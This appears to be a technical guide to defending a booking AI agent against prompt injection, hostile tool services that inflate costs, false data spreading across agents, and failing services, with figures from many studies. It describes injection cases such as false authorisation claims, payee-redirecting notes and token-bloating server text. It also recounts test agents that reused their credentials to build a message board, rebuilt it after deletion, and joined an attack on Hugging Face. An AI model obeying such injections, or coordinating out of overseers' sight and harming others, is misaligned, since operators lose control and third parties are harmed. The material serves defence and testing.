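Training a model to resist injections can also have side effects. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, compared Llama 3.3 70B with SecAlign, a version trained this way. When a user had asked only for a summary of emails, the original model wrongly replied to 54.0% of emails that claimed prior authorization, and SecAlign replied to 88.2%. In a separate test of flagging suspicious emails, the original flagged 89.8% of the injections and SecAlign flagged 54.6%. These results cover only one older model, but they are a reason to test a hardened model on ordinary work as well.

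Operators who can't train a model can put reminders in its prompt. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, repeating the user's request after each API reply lowered the attack success rate from 17.0% to 10.4% without reducing the number of tasks completed. *Will the User Ever Know?* (2026) found that such prompts helped inconsistently and sometimes not at all. They are worth adding because they have so little downside, but an operator can't rely on them.

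### Filtering replies

A filter checks each reply before it reaches the agent's model, and removes or blocks anything that looks like an injected instruction. Anthropic's filters reduced Shade's per-attempt success rate against Fable 5.1 from 9.26% to 2.05%, and the number of coding scenarios Shade broke from 31 to 18. In *Will the User Ever Know?*, a detector reduced the success rate of one attack on a large Qwen model from 55.4% to 12.4%.

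DRIFT's isolator had the best balance of security and completed tasks in Zhang and colleagues' comparison, and it removed legitimate content in only 1% to 5% of the runs they examined. It cut the success rate of attacks on the agent's goal to 2.4%, but attacks that misstated a fact about the current situation still succeeded 12.1% of the time. A filter would probably remove the request for a passport number but would be more likely to miss the false exchange rate, which looks like ordinary fare information.

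Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested this weakness with pairs of business emails that differed in one clause. Only one version claimed that the company had already authorised the assistant to reply. Two of Meta's injection detectors distinguished the versions barely better than chance. The detectors were given only the emails, which cannot show whether the company has actually given permission.

### Passing on only typed fields

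A stricter approach is to keep free text away from the model that chooses actions. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) uses two models. One reads the untrusted text but can't call tools, and it may pass on only whole numbers, decimals, true-or-false values and choices from a fixed list. The other model uses those values to decide what to do.

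For the booking agent, the program could reduce each fare to a price, a currency code from a list, two times and a true-or-false value for "refundable". None of these fields can hold a sentence about passports. If the employee needs to see the airline's note, the program can display it without showing it to the model that can call tools.

Jacob and colleagues built three agents this way and attacked each with a fixed injection.

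| Agent | Attack success, unprotected → protected | Tasks completed, unprotected → protected |
|---|---|---|
| Online shopping (GPT-4o) | 31.7% → 0% | 21.8% → 22.4% |
| Scheduling meetings (GPT-4o) | 63.0% → 0% | 90.0% → 91.0% |
| Fixing software bugs (GPT-5.2) | 98.9% → 0% | 68.3% → 45.0% |

The zeros follow from the design, since a number can't contain a command. How much the agent's performance suffers depends on how much of the useful information fits into the fields. A list of possible meeting times fits easily, while a bug report loses the explanation a programmer would need. Flight search is closer to scheduling, but if a fare requires a transit visa and the designer provided no field for that, the agent won't know.

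Looser versions are easier to build and offer less protection. In *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* (2026), a model states in advance what data it expects and then extracts only that from the reply. An instruction could still get through if one of the expected items is free text. *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw* (2026) gave one agent the untrusted content and another the dangerous tools, and had them communicate in JSON. No attack succeeded, but 63.7% of the injections reached the first agent's summaries. The operator therefore also has to restrict what each field can contain, because putting text into a named field doesn't by itself keep injections out.

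### Separating the planner from the reader

Typed fields still let outside data influence the agent's next step. CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) makes the plan before the agent reads anything untrusted. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on CaMeL, describes how CaMeL works. A planning model sees only the user's request and writes a short program that sets out which tools to call and how data will pass between them. A second model, which has no tools, extracts details from replies when the program calls it. Ordinary code runs the program and makes the tool calls.

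A hostile note can mislead the reading model, but that model can't add a step to the plan. If the plan contains no email to an outside address, the note can't make the agent send one. The note can still change a value the plan uses, such as the name of a payee. CaMeL therefore labels every value with its origin, and the code checks those labels against a policy before each call.

Zhang and colleagues' figure of 13.3% for completed tasks is probably a poor guide to how CaMeL would affect a booking agent. They wrote their own policies, which required values such as recipients and amounts to come from trusted fields, but many of their tasks depend on values that the agent finds only while working. An operator that knows its payees in advance should lose fewer tasks, though only a test on real bookings can show how many it would lose.

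Newer designs try to extend the approach. CaMeLoT adds temporal logic, a formal way of stating what must happen and in what order, so that software can check a plan before running it. A rule might require a confirmation email at some point after every payment. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) applies CaMeL to systems of several agents, where an injection that an outsider stores in a database can pass from one agent to the next.

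### One booking under a provenance rule

A provenance rule states which sources may supply each argument of a call. For the booking agent's payments, the operator might write the following.

| Value | Permitted source |
|---|---|
| Payee | The company's own list of suppliers |
| Price in dollars | The price field in the flight service's reply |
| Exchange rate | The rate field in the currency service's reply |
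| Spending limit | The employee's request |

Suppose the flight service offers a refundable ticket for $860. The attached note claims that payments now go to a new account. The booking then proceeds like this:

1. The planning model, which has seen only the request, writes a plan to search for flights, convert the price, stop if it is over €800, pay and email the employee.
2. The program stores 860 with the label "flight service, price" and the text of the note with the label "flight service, note".
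3. The currency service returns a rate of 0.90. The program calculates €774 and gives the result the labels of both values that went into it.
4. Before paying, the program checks the arguments. The price and the rate came from permitted fields, and the amount is below the limit. The payee comes from the company's list, so the payment goes through.

Suppose the planning model mistakenly instructed the reading model to look for the payee in the reply. The reading model would return the attacker's account, labelled "flight service, note". The program would refuse the payment because no text from the flight service may determine the payee, so it wouldn't have to identify the note as an attack. For the same reason, a note that gives an exchange rate of 0.84 does not affect the calculation.

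The labels have to apply to individual fields. If everything from the flight service had the same label, the program would have to accept or reject the note and the price together. The labels must also carry over to anything calculated or summarized from the labeled data, or an attacker's value could lose its label before it reaches the payment.

The rule can't detect a false price. If the flight service leaves tax out of its price, as in the earlier example of version 2.4, the number still arrives in the right field from the right source, and the program pays. A dishonest service could also quote a low fare to win the booking and charge more later. Every defence against injection has this limit, because it restricts what a reply can make the agent do without checking whether the reply is true. To check the price, the operator still needs a fresh quote, a second source or a comparison with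 the final charge.

### Approval of consequential actions

The last chance to stop an attack is just before the agent acts. The program can hold a payment or an outgoing email until a person, or a rule in code, approves it. *NetInjectBench* (2026) tested a rule that required proof of authorization, using three small models as agents that manage computer networks. Under strong attacks, the rule allowed no unsafe actions, while unsafe actions occurred in 37.8% of cases with a safety prompt and 15.0% with a second model acting as judge. The attacks had no way to supply the required proof, however, so the rule's security depends on how well the process that issues the proof is protected.

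Checking only the type of action isn't enough. In Zhang and colleagues' closer analysis of two models, Progent and the full version of DRIFT blocked fewer than 10% of the tampered calls because the calls used tools that the task needed. For example, a payment for a flight looks normal in a booking, even if the payee is wrong. Both systems also sometimes blocked legitimate calls, so the agents completed fewer tasks.

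A human approver needs to see the payee, the full amount and where each came from. In Invariant Labs' WhatsApp demonstration, the user approved a message whose stolen contents were off the edge of the window. The program must also check that the approval comes from a person. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes a flaw in Anthropic's Claude for Chrome that let another browser extension forge a user's click and start built-in tasks, including one that read the user's email.

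None of these studies measured how often people notice a tampered request. At forty bookings a week, approving each payment takes little time. If the agent also asks for approval before every search, employees will probably start approving without reading. An approver who sees only the agent's figures will approve a false price unless it looks wrong.

### Better models or guarantees in the design

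Researchers disagree about how far better models can solve the problem. Wallace and colleagues, who are among the more hopeful, expect each stronger model to help train a stronger attacker, which then makes the next model more resistant. They hope this cycle will keep pace with real attackers, but acknowledge that robustness is "far from solved". Training also has the advantage of leaving the agent free to read a note and use what it learns.

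Other researchers want security that doesn't depend on the model's judgement. Jacob and colleagues argue that detectors and trained models keep failing against attackers who adapt, while restricting what data can reach the planner works with any model. The survey *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) also treats injection as an architectural problem, because models don't reliably separate trusted instructions from untrusted text.

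Kurakin and colleagues found that newer Gemini models were far more resistant to attack than older ones, but that stronger models were also better attackers. Gemini 4 Argon withstood 150 attempts in every scenario when the attacker ran on Gemini 3.6 Flash, but in only 87% of scenarios when the attacker ran on Gemini 4 Argon. With the same change of attacker, Gemini 3.8 Flash fell from 76% to 34%. A company that keeps the same model for a year may therefore become less secure as attackers move to stronger ones. Kurakin and colleagues conclude that hardening the model shouldn't be the only defence.

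Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian doubt that fixed rules can solve the problem either. In one of their examples, an email asks for a travel refund and claims that the department head has approved it. An agent that ignores all such claims will refuse refunds that the department head did approve, but if it accepts them, an attacker can get a refund by falsely claiming approval. They argue informally that no fixed policy can stop every attack of this kind without blocking some legitimate requests.

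Their argument depends on the agent having no way to check the claim. A company can often provide one, for example by recording approvals in its own system and having the program look there instead of in the email. This is harder for an assistant that regularly deals with strangers and unfamiliar requests, so it will have to rely more on the model's judgement.

The booking agent is an easier case because few of its actions can do serious damage, and the company knows in advance whom it pays and which addresses may receive passport data. A rule in code can fix the payee and the email recipients with little reduction in completed bookings. The model can then read the notes and compare the flights. A mistake there might lead to a worse itinerary, but it can't send money or a passport number to a stranger.

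## Limiting the cost and spread of a bad service

Rules about payees and email addresses don't limit how many calls a service can cause the agent to make, or what happens to the service's data after a booking ends. A flight service can return accurate fares, trigger no forbidden action and still run up a large bill. If the agent saves a false exchange rate in its memory, the rate can affect bookings long after the currency service has recovered.

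### Why long tasks cost so much

Companies usually pay for a model by the token, a short piece of text, and the model reads the whole conversation again at every step. The company therefore pays for a reply from the flight service when it arrives and again at each later step. If the model runs *N* times, starts with *P* tokens and gets *T* more with each reply, the total number of tokens it reads is:

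*N* × *P* + *T* × *N*(*N* − 1)/2

If the starting prompt is 3,000 tokens and each reply adds 1,000, an agent that makes twenty tool calls for a booking needs twenty-one model calls and reads 273,000 tokens in total. With sixty tool calls, it reads about 2 million, more than seven times as many. Discounts for repeated text reduce the effect on the bill but don't remove it.

*Persistent Billable State* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) studied attackers who run up costs by controlling the replies of a service the operator has already approved. In tests on six model families, no normal session cost more than $0.025. Of the 69 attack sessions with a known price, 51 cost more than $0.10, and the most expensive cost $3.40. The tool descriptions never changed, so checking their hashes would not have detected the attacks.

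### An attack that leaves the answer correct

*Beyond Max Tokens* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tests how much an attacker can raise the cost of a task that the agent still completes. The attacker controls an MCP server and may change only its text, such as argument descriptions, progress messages and error messages. The tool's name and final result stay the same, and the attacker can't alter the model, the agent's software or the user's request. The attack begins only after the agent has chosen the tool for a legitimate reason.

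The altered server presents a simple request as a procedure with several stages, has the model write a lot of text at each one, and withholds the result until the end. The model does the extra work as if it were a normal part of using the tool. A search program found effective wording by trying small edits and keeping those that raised the cost without making the task fail.

The tests covered Llama 3.3 70B, a DeepSeek version of Llama 70B, Qwen3 32B, Mistral Large, Seed 32B and GLM-4.5-Air on 464 requests from two benchmarks. The largest increase in output was 658-fold, for Mistral Large on one benchmark, where the average rose from 87 tokens per request to 57,255. The smallest was 66-fold, and the median across the twelve combinations of model and benchmark was about 244-fold. In 76% to 96% of cases, the attack worked and the answer was still correct. Without an attack, the models completed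 84% to 100% of tasks. Other requests running on the same hardware slowed to about half their normal speed.

The 658-fold figure compares output tokens, not total cost, and it depends on how much the model normally writes. Under attack, all twelve averages were between 57,000 and 91,000 tokens, and Mistral Large had the highest multiple mainly because it normally wrote only 87. If a booking usually takes 4,000 output tokens and a similar attack adds 60,000, the total is 16 times the usual amount. The experiment also used a simulator, fixed tool results, requests that needed only one tool, and models that are now old.

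Most of the defences failed. A filter for statistically unusual text didn't work because the attack's wording looked as ordinary as real tool documentation. Asking the model whether its own behavior was suspicious caught under 3% of attacks, as did two safety models that read the full record. The safety models look for harmful content, which the attack didn't contain. Limits on tokens and tool calls capped the cost, but the attack usually still worked within them and used as much of the allowance as it could.

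Tests on more realistic agents found smaller increases. *SkillBloat* (2026) attacked coding agents through malicious skills, instruction files that an agent loads for particular jobs. Across four combinations of agent and model, the best attacks averaged increases of 5.4-fold to 10.2-fold, with a maximum of 75.9-fold. One very simple task with GPT-5.5 cost $5.41 instead of $0.21. According to Zhang and colleagues, *Clawdrain* (2026) measured a six- to sevenfold increase in a realistic installation of the OpenClaw agent.

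A booking that normally costs $0.10 would cost $1 after a tenfold increase. If its whole cost rose 658-fold, it would cost $65.80, and forty bookings a week would cost $2,632 instead of $4. An operator should set limits with the 658-fold increase in mind, but a tenfold increase is a better guess at what an attack would do.

### Attacks, loops and heavy users

A high bill can also come from a bug or from the agent's own users, and each cause needs a different response.

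| Cause | What the records show | Response |
|---|---|---|
| A hostile service prolongs tasks | Ordinary requests cost far more when they use one service, and the answers are usually right | Restrict or disconnect the service |
| An accidental loop | One task repeats a call or a cycle of calls, often without finishing | Stop the task and fix the bug |
| A user floods the agent with requests | Many tasks of normal cost from one account, until the API quota runs out | Limit requests per user |

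OWASP's resource overload entry (T4) covers the first and third. A per-task cost limit does little about the third, because every task is cheap.

### Limits per call, task, service and day

The operator needs several limits, because an attacker can stay below any single one. For the booking agent, they might look like this.

| Limit | Example | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Per call | 10 seconds, 5,000 tokens of reply, 1,000 tokens of model output | A long series of small calls |
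| Per task | 60 tool calls and $0.50 | Many tasks that each stay just below the limit |
| Per service | 30 flight searches and $0.30 per booking | An attack spread over several services |
| Per day | $5 for all bookings | Anything spent before the total reaches $5 |

The limit on model output matters because the attack in *Beyond Max Tokens* made the model write long tool calls. A flight search, by comparison, needs only two airports and some dates. The limit must still leave room for the model's reasoning, which also counts as output. *SkillBloat* found that output caps could prevent agents from finishing tasks.

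A monthly budget can't replace these limits because, as Microsoft points out, it takes effect only after the expensive run has finished. Microsoft recommends tagging every call with its run and acting during the run. The operator also can't rely on the services to limit costs. When Zhang and colleagues audited 95 randomly chosen public repositories of MCP servers and connection software, they found a relevant safeguard in 17, and only one of these limited cost.

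Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Bounded Autonomy*, describe a stricter way to enforce a token budget. The operator's program divides the task into fixed subtasks and gives each a single budget, based on how many tokens normal runs used. Before each model call, the program calculates the most tokens the call could use, including the longest permitted output, and refuses the call if that exceeds the remaining budget. Retrying or making a new plan doesn't renew the budget. An interrupted subtask can draw on a shared recovery fund, which also never refills. This method suits bookings, where the steps are known in advance, better than open-ended research.

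The program can also make each step cheaper by shortening old replies. In tests by Zhang and colleagues with two providers, keeping the full history raised the average cost of a session by 21% to 36%. Agents completed only 2 of 12 tasks that depended on old replies when those replies were deleted, but completed 10 with one provider and 11 with the other when the replies were compressed. For example, a booking agent could keep the five best fares and drop the rest of the search results.

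### Checking for progress

Many programs stop an agent that makes the same call several times in a row. This check misses loops in which a small detail, such as a page number, changes each time. *Overthinking Loops in Agents* (2026) found that calls that each seemed reasonable but together made no progress increased token use 5.5-fold to 142.4-fold.

A better check counts the calls since the agent last obtained something the task requires. A flight booking requires suitable fares, a current exchange rate, a chosen flight, a charge number and a confirmation email. If eight flight searches in a row add no suitable fare, the program can pause and show the employee what it has found. Some legitimate searches for scarce flights will also trigger this check, so the program should ask before cancelling.

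The service's own progress reports shouldn't count as evidence of progress, since a hostile server can falsely report that it has finished stage three of six. In the design by Chen and colleagues, a subtask counts as complete only when the program has confirmed the result in the business application's records. For a payment, that would mean finding the charge in the company's account.

### A fixed cap or a multiple of the usual cost

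A spending cap per task can be the same amount for every task or a multiple of what similar tasks usually cost. Suppose 1,000 bookings consist of 950 return trips at about $0.10 each, 40 multi-city trips at about $0.70 each and 10 group bookings at about $3 each.

| Cap | Most that an attacked return trip can cost | Legitimate bookings stopped |
|---|---|---|
| $5 for every booking | $5.00 | None |
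| $1 for every booking | $1.00 | 10 group bookings |
| Five times the cost of a return trip, for every booking | $0.50 | 40 multi-city trips and 10 group bookings |
| Five times the usual cost of each type | $0.50 | Only those that are very long for their type |

The last option is the best here, but the program should determine the task type from the employee's request before the agent reads any outside data. Otherwise, a hostile reply could get a return trip classified as a "group booking" with a $15 cap. The program should also calculate the usual cost from a fixed set of normal runs, because an attacker could raise a cap based on a running average by gradually inflating costs. A new type of task has no usual cost yet, so it needs a fixed cap at first.

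An attacker can still make every return trip cost $0.45. Forty trips a week would then cost $18 instead of $4, which is affordable but should show up in a weekly comparison of costs by service.

A cap also lets the attacker stop bookings by using up their budgets. The limit per service reduces this risk, because the agent can drop the expensive flight service and finish with another. When a task reaches its cap, the program should save its progress and ask the employee whether to continue. It should also keep a small reserve for finishing steps already begun, so the money doesn't run out between the payment and the confirmation email.

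### How one false result spreads

Suppose the currency service returns an incorrect rate of 0.84 on Monday morning, and the booking agent saves it in its memory. On Tuesday the agent uses the saved rate instead of calling the service. An expenses agent then uses it to approve a hotel bill. A reporting agent finds the rate in both agents' records and describes it as confirmed, although both records come from the same bad reply. The service has been working correctly since Monday afternoon, so calling it again won't explain the problem.

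*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) describes this as an error gaining authority each time an agent relays it. An attacker can also plant the error. In one of OWASP's scenarios, an attacker keeps repeating a false pricing rule until an AI travel agent's memory lists charter flights as free, then books flights without paying.

The first error in a failed run can be hard to find. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) traced 95 failed runs and found a median of five recorded steps between the first error and the visible problem. Typically, an agent formed a false belief about the task and passed it to another agent, which acted on it.

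### Experiments on fault propagation

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, planted one false claim, an outdated notice about a change of data source, in six multi-agent frameworks. In five of them, every agent adopted the claim, even where some agents were assigned to review the work. The test probably overstates how easily a false API reply would spread, because the researchers put the claim in the first agent's system instructions, which models weigh more heavily than tool results.

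In two frameworks where a coordinator directs several workers, a false claim reached all agents when it started with the coordinator. When it started with a worker, the infection rate was only 10% in one framework and 16% in the other. The booking system's coordinator should therefore receive exchange rates only after the program has checked them.

The false claim rarely reached the final result when the researchers inserted it as an ordinary message, but when they presented it as company policy, it did so in 85% to 100% of cases in five frameworks and 32% to 52% in the sixth.

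*MAS-FIRE* (Jia, Deng and colleagues, 2026) injected 15 kinds of fault into three systems, each tested on both GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3. MetaGPT writes code in a fixed series of stages (164 tasks). Table-Critic answers questions about tables, with one agent judging another's work (400 tasks). Camel shops online through a dialogue between two agents (251 tasks). The table shows some of the results, each given as the share of normally solved tasks that the system still solved with the fault injected.

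| Fault | System | GPT-5 | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A plausible false statement replaces a true one | MetaGPT | 45% | 23% |
| The plan contains impossible steps | MetaGPT | 56% | 44% |
| The plan contains impossible steps | Table-Critic | Over 89% | Over 89% |
| The judging agent has orders to trust the other agent | Table-Critic | 6% | 71% |
| Messages arrive repeatedly or go to the wrong agents | MetaGPT | Over 93% | Over 93% |

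The fault in the first row most resembles a false API result, and more than half of the tasks failed even with the stronger model. Jia and colleagues credit Table-Critic's resilience to its cycle of criticism and correction. That is plausible, but the systems also did different kinds of work, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the design. In the fourth row, GPT-5 did much worse than DeepSeek-V3 because it followed the faulty instruction to trust the other agent, while DeepSeek-V3 often ignored that instruction. MetaGPT handled the message faults well because ordinary code filters out duplicates before they reach a model.

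Current frontier models also pass on false data. In *Airlock*, Zhan, Forough and colleagues (2026) had groups of agents prepare real meeting rooms from a shared calendar. The six setups included GPT-6.1 Sol, Gemini 4 and Claude Opus 5.5. In every run where the researchers corrupted one booking, the agent that read it accepted it. The agents probably had no easy way to know that the booking was false, so the result reflects the lack of a second source more than the models' judgement.

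### Containing bad data

Each agent should have its own key and quota for each service, so that the company can cut off one agent or service without stopping the rest. If five agents share a key for the flight service, revoking it stops all five, and one agent stuck in a loop can use up the quota for all five. The company's total limit should still apply to all its agents together.

Every stored fact also needs a label. For the false rate, it might contain the following.

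| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Value | $1 = €0.84 |
| Source | Currency service, rate field |
| Retrieved | Monday, 09:14 |
| Expires | Monday, 10:14 |
| Independent confirmation | None |
| Used in | Two bookings and one hotel approval |

The expiry time alone would have stopped the agent from using the rate on Tuesday. If a second agent repeats the rate, that doesn't count as independent confirmation. Anything calculated from the rate carries the same label, as under the provenance rule for payments. The program has to attach labels consistently, because *Where Reliability Lives* (2026) found that false attributions rose from 3.9% to 38.2% of verdicts when only half of the records carried their source.

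Labels help only if the program acts on them. Xie and colleagues built a layer that splits messages into single claims, checks each claim against confirmed facts and blocks any that contradict those facts. Its fastest mode kept the false claim out of the final result in 89% of runs. The strictest mode did so in 94%, but used almost three times as many tokens per usable result. In a separate test without the blocking step, only 3.1% of runs stayed clean, compared with 2.2% with no protection, even though the checks used nearly five times as many tokens.

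When a service comes under suspicion, the program should quarantine that service's data by keeping the records but preventing agents from using them. Zhan and colleagues compared ways of doing this in 42 runs with false data, using scripted agents and an alert that correctly identified the source.

| What the operator stops | Runs with no wrong action after the alert | Unaffected work kept (median) |
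|---|---|---|
| The agent that produced the false data | 12 of 42 | 94% |
| All agents | 42 of 42 | 0% |
| Every task that the false data reached | 42 of 42 | 83% |
| Only the actions that the false data could affect | 42 of 42 | 100% |

Stopping one agent often failed because others had already read its output. The third and fourth methods need a complete record of which agent read what. The difference between them wasn't statistically significant in matched runs, so the third, which is simpler, is a reasonable default. In the meeting-room test, however, the third method kept an assistant from answering questions about the day's schedule, while the fourth let it answer five of six correctly.

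Completed actions are hard to reverse. Restoring an earlier checkpoint changes the agent's records but doesn't cancel a ticket or recall an email, and running the task again from that point can repeat the actions. When Zhan and colleagues tested this kind of rollback in LangGraph, a common framework, it repeated 25 external actions. For each action the agent can take, the operator should define a compensating action, such as a refund for a payment or a correction for an email. The operator should also identify actions that have none, such as buying a non-refundable ticket, and require a stricter check before the agent takes them.

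### Responding to an incident

Public reports of false API data spreading through a production system are scarce. In the case Wu described, an error page in a store of news items became a false report to the user. A much larger case of spread, in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests in July 2026, involved misbehaving agents instead of bad data. Zhan and colleagues recount that agents used their legitimate credentials to turn a shared software repository into a message board. Monitoring flagged the activity, but the run continued because nobody recognised its significance. OpenAI later halted the experiments and wiped the repository, but new agents built another board within two days. About 1,200 agents used it, and about 700 joined an attack on the company Hugging Face.

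Deleting the messages didn't help for long, apparently because new agents could still create a shared board. An operator should cut off access before cleaning up. For the false exchange rate, the steps might be:

1. Hold all payments and outgoing emails that depend on the currency service. Searches and unrelated bookings can continue.
2. Disconnect the service and, if an attack is possible, revoke the credentials it could have seen.
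3. Copy the logs, replies and memory before anyone changes them. The security team may need them, and they show what the agents knew at the time.
4. Compare saved rates with an independent source to find when the errors began. If that isn't possible, treat everything since the last verified rate as suspect.
5. Quarantine those rates and everything calculated from them, in the memory of every agent that received them. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) lists who wrote a record, who received it and which later records need repair as the questions to answer here. End any running conversations that contain a suspect rate, because the model can still read it there.
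6. List the completed bookings that used a suspect rate. Reverse the ones that broke the €800 limit, starting with those whose free cancellation period ends first, and tell the employees affected.
7. Reconnect the service with new credentials and low limits. Let it supply rates for comparing fares at first, and allow payments to depend on it again only after its rates have matched a second source for several days.

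## Testing an agent against failing and hostile services

An operator can test these defences before a real incident with fault injection, which means deliberately causing controlled failures and observing how the system responds. Waiting for real failures takes too long. If 0.5% of payments fail and a company makes forty bookings a week, its booking agent meets a failed payment about once every five weeks, while a test can produce a hundred in an afternoon. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) adds that some faults depend on rare timing or are too dangerous to wait for in a live system.

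### The procedure

For the booking agent, a test might go like this:

1. Choose tasks with an end state that code can check. In a travel task from Gupta (2026), in *ReliabilityBench*, the agent has to book the cheapest flight from London to Paris for Bob. It passes only if the records show a confirmed reservation in Bob's name on the flight that costs 300, not the one that costs 500.
2. Build a sandbox with test versions of the four services, and reset it to the same state before every run. No test should buy a real ticket.
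3. Run every task several times without faults and save the replies.
4. Place a proxy, a program that can pass on or alter replies, between the agent and its services. Repeat some clean runs through it to confirm that the proxy itself changes nothing.
5. Write down what should happen, then inject one fault at a known point. For example, if the payment service charges the card and the reply gets lost, the company should pay only once and the agent should report the ticket correctly.
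6. Compare the records, the agent's calls and its final message with those from the clean runs.
7. Apply a fix and rerun the same fault. Then rerun the clean tasks and the other faults, because a retry that rescues a flight search might also pay twice for a ticket.

Stating the expected result in advance is a principle of chaos engineering, the practice of injecting faults into systems that are in use. *Maximizing Error Injection Realism for Chaos Engineering with System Calls* (2020) lists others, such as basing faults on real events and limiting side effects. Chaos engineers test in production because very large systems are almost impossible to reproduce elsewhere. A booking agent is small enough to reproduce, so it is better to test it in a sandbox.

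The proxy's position determines what the test covers. If it sits between the services and the operator's program, the retries, data checks and circuit breakers can act as they would in normal use. If it sits between the program and the model, the test covers only the model's reaction. A release decision needs a test of the complete system. An engineer can also test the code without the model, as Xu did by fixing the model's proposed actions before injecting any faults.

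### AgentCheck

*AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) presents a tool that automates much of this procedure for agents that use MCP. AgentCheck records every tool call and its reply during a clean run, then runs the agent again with the recorded replies, changing only one of them. Any call that isn't in the recording goes to the real tool. The developer can then switch on a fix and repeat the same fault in a third run.

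The researchers tested five agent setups on 120 scenarios, ten for each of 12 fault types. The table shows how many scenarios each setup passed.

| Agent | Execution faults (of 40) | Bad data (of 40) | Hostile content (of 40) | Total (of 120) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 39 | 29 | 37 | 105 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (same result in two setups) | 40 | 19 | 37 | 96 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 39 | 15 | 35 | 89 |
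| Llama 3.3 70B | 26 | 13 | 38 | 77 |

The execution faults were timeouts, server errors, refused permissions and renamed fields. The bad data was outdated, contradictory, irrelevant or empty. All the agents did worst on bad data, which fits the earlier studies of quiet failures. In one scenario, the user asked for India's current population, and the altered reply gave the 2011 census figure of 1.21 billion, labelled with its year. Three of the five setups presented that figure as current. Mazumder and Lia wrote the bad-data scenarios themselves and treat the pattern as a hypothesis. Newer models may do better.

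Automatic retries, one of the fixes tested on Llama, raised the number of timeout scenarios the model passed from 3 to 10 out of 10, but it never passed more than 4 of the stale-data scenarios. Retries also raised the result for refused permissions from 3 to 10, even though repeating a request doesn't normally grant permission. This is probably because AgentCheck changed only one reply, so the retry reached a tool that had never actually refused the request. A fix that passes this test might therefore fail against a real 403 (Forbidden) error, which would come back on every call.

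### Fault mix, persistence and timing

The mix of faults in a test can affect an agent's score as much as the choice of model. GPT-4.1 mini passed 39 of 40 scenarios with execution faults and 15 of 40 with bad data. It would score about 92% on a test with 90% execution faults and 10% bad data, but about 68% if the two were evenly split.

An operator should test each fault the same number of times to find weaknesses. It should then weight the results by how often each fault occurs in its own telemetry and, for quiet faults, in its sample checks. Results for attacks should stay separate because attacks have no stable frequency.

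Each fault also needs separate tests in which it occurs on a single call, in bursts, and on every call until the task ends. An agent that always retries will look excellent if every injected fault clears after one call.

The timing of a failure matters most for actions that change something. Tests of payments should cover a lost request, a lost reply and a charge that goes through after the agent has stopped waiting.

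ReliabilityBench tests fault types separately. Gupta ran 1,280 trials of two kinds of agent on 20 tasks in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping. The agents succeeded in 98.75% of trials with only timeouts, 97.5% with only partial replies and 93.75% with only rate limits. Gupta concludes that rate limits do the most damage because agents give up instead of waiting. That is plausible, but each figure comes from 80 trials, so the gap between timeouts and rate limits is only four trials. The models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, are also old. Rewording the requests lowered the success rate from 96.9% to 88.1%, so a test should also vary how employees phrase a booking.

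### Faults that never reach the agent

An agent can pass a test because the injected fault never affected it. If the proxy is set to break the fifth flight search and the agent makes only four, the fault never occurs. Even if it occurs, it may have no effect, as Kaynar and colleagues found in some of their runs with incomplete data.

*When Agentic Executions Fail* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) checked whether the injected faults had occurred in AgentChaosBench, which has 250 runs with faults and 25 without. It compared each faulty run with a clean run of the same task and looked for a specific sign of the fault. For a loop, the sign was at least three identical calls, and for an oversized reply it was an output more than 1.3 times as large as in the clean run. Some faults were still hard to confirm. A delay of about 15 seconds between two agents changed the measured time by between −3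 and +26 seconds, because the agents' own working time varied. An operator should log each altered reply as it enters the program, and exclude runs in which the fault never occurred instead of counting them as passes.

Software below the agent can also remove the fault. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, define fault robustness as:

fault robustness = success rate with faults ÷ success rate without faults, capped at 1

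An agent that falls from 90% to 81% scores 0.9. The researchers set their injector to affect 20% of calls. But according to their published pseudocode, the injector then tries up to three times to complete the call normally, with success probabilities of 30%, 50% and 70%. All three tries fail in 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 10.5% of cases, so the agent meets a fault in only about 2% of calls. An agent that makes ten calls per task would meet no faults in about 81% of tasks. Explicit errors, which agents handle best, make up 90% of the injected faults.

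This probably explains part of the high scores on Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, where fault robustness ranges from 0.81 to 1.00 across 15 agents. Eight agents score 1.00, including the one with the lowest accuracy (16.7%), so an agent can have a perfect ratio and still fail most tasks with or without faults. Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* also reports a fault robustness of 1.00, with an accuracy of 79.5% on airline customer-service tasks. An operator should look at the success rates with and without faults as well as the ratio. The newest models on the tracker, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, came out in April and May 2026, so it doesn't show how the current generation performs.

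Princeton also found that agents could reach the answers to some test questions, for example in a file stored next to the task. In a booking test, the agent shouldn't be able to read the file that defines the correct end state.

### Two clean runs can already differ

If an agent succeeds without a fault and fails with one, the difference may be due to chance. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran 12 setups of coding agents ten times each on the same 500 tasks. Each setup's highest and lowest scores were between 2.2 and 6.0 percentage points apart. Setting the temperature to 0, which should make the model always choose the most likely next token, didn't remove the variation. In one pair of runs, the model's reasoning was identical for 93 tokens, then continued with "Let me search" in one run and "Let me check" in the other. The agent looked in different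 places in the two runs and solved the task in only one of them.

AgentCheck shows similar variation, although Mazumder and Lia also used temperature 0. Without any fixes, Llama passed 77 scenarios in the main comparison but 72 in the batch they used to test fixes.

Rabanser and colleagues measure this kind of consistency for each task as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeed. The result is 1 if all runs succeed or all fail, and 0 if exactly half succeed. An agent that completes a booking in four out of five runs scores only 0.36.

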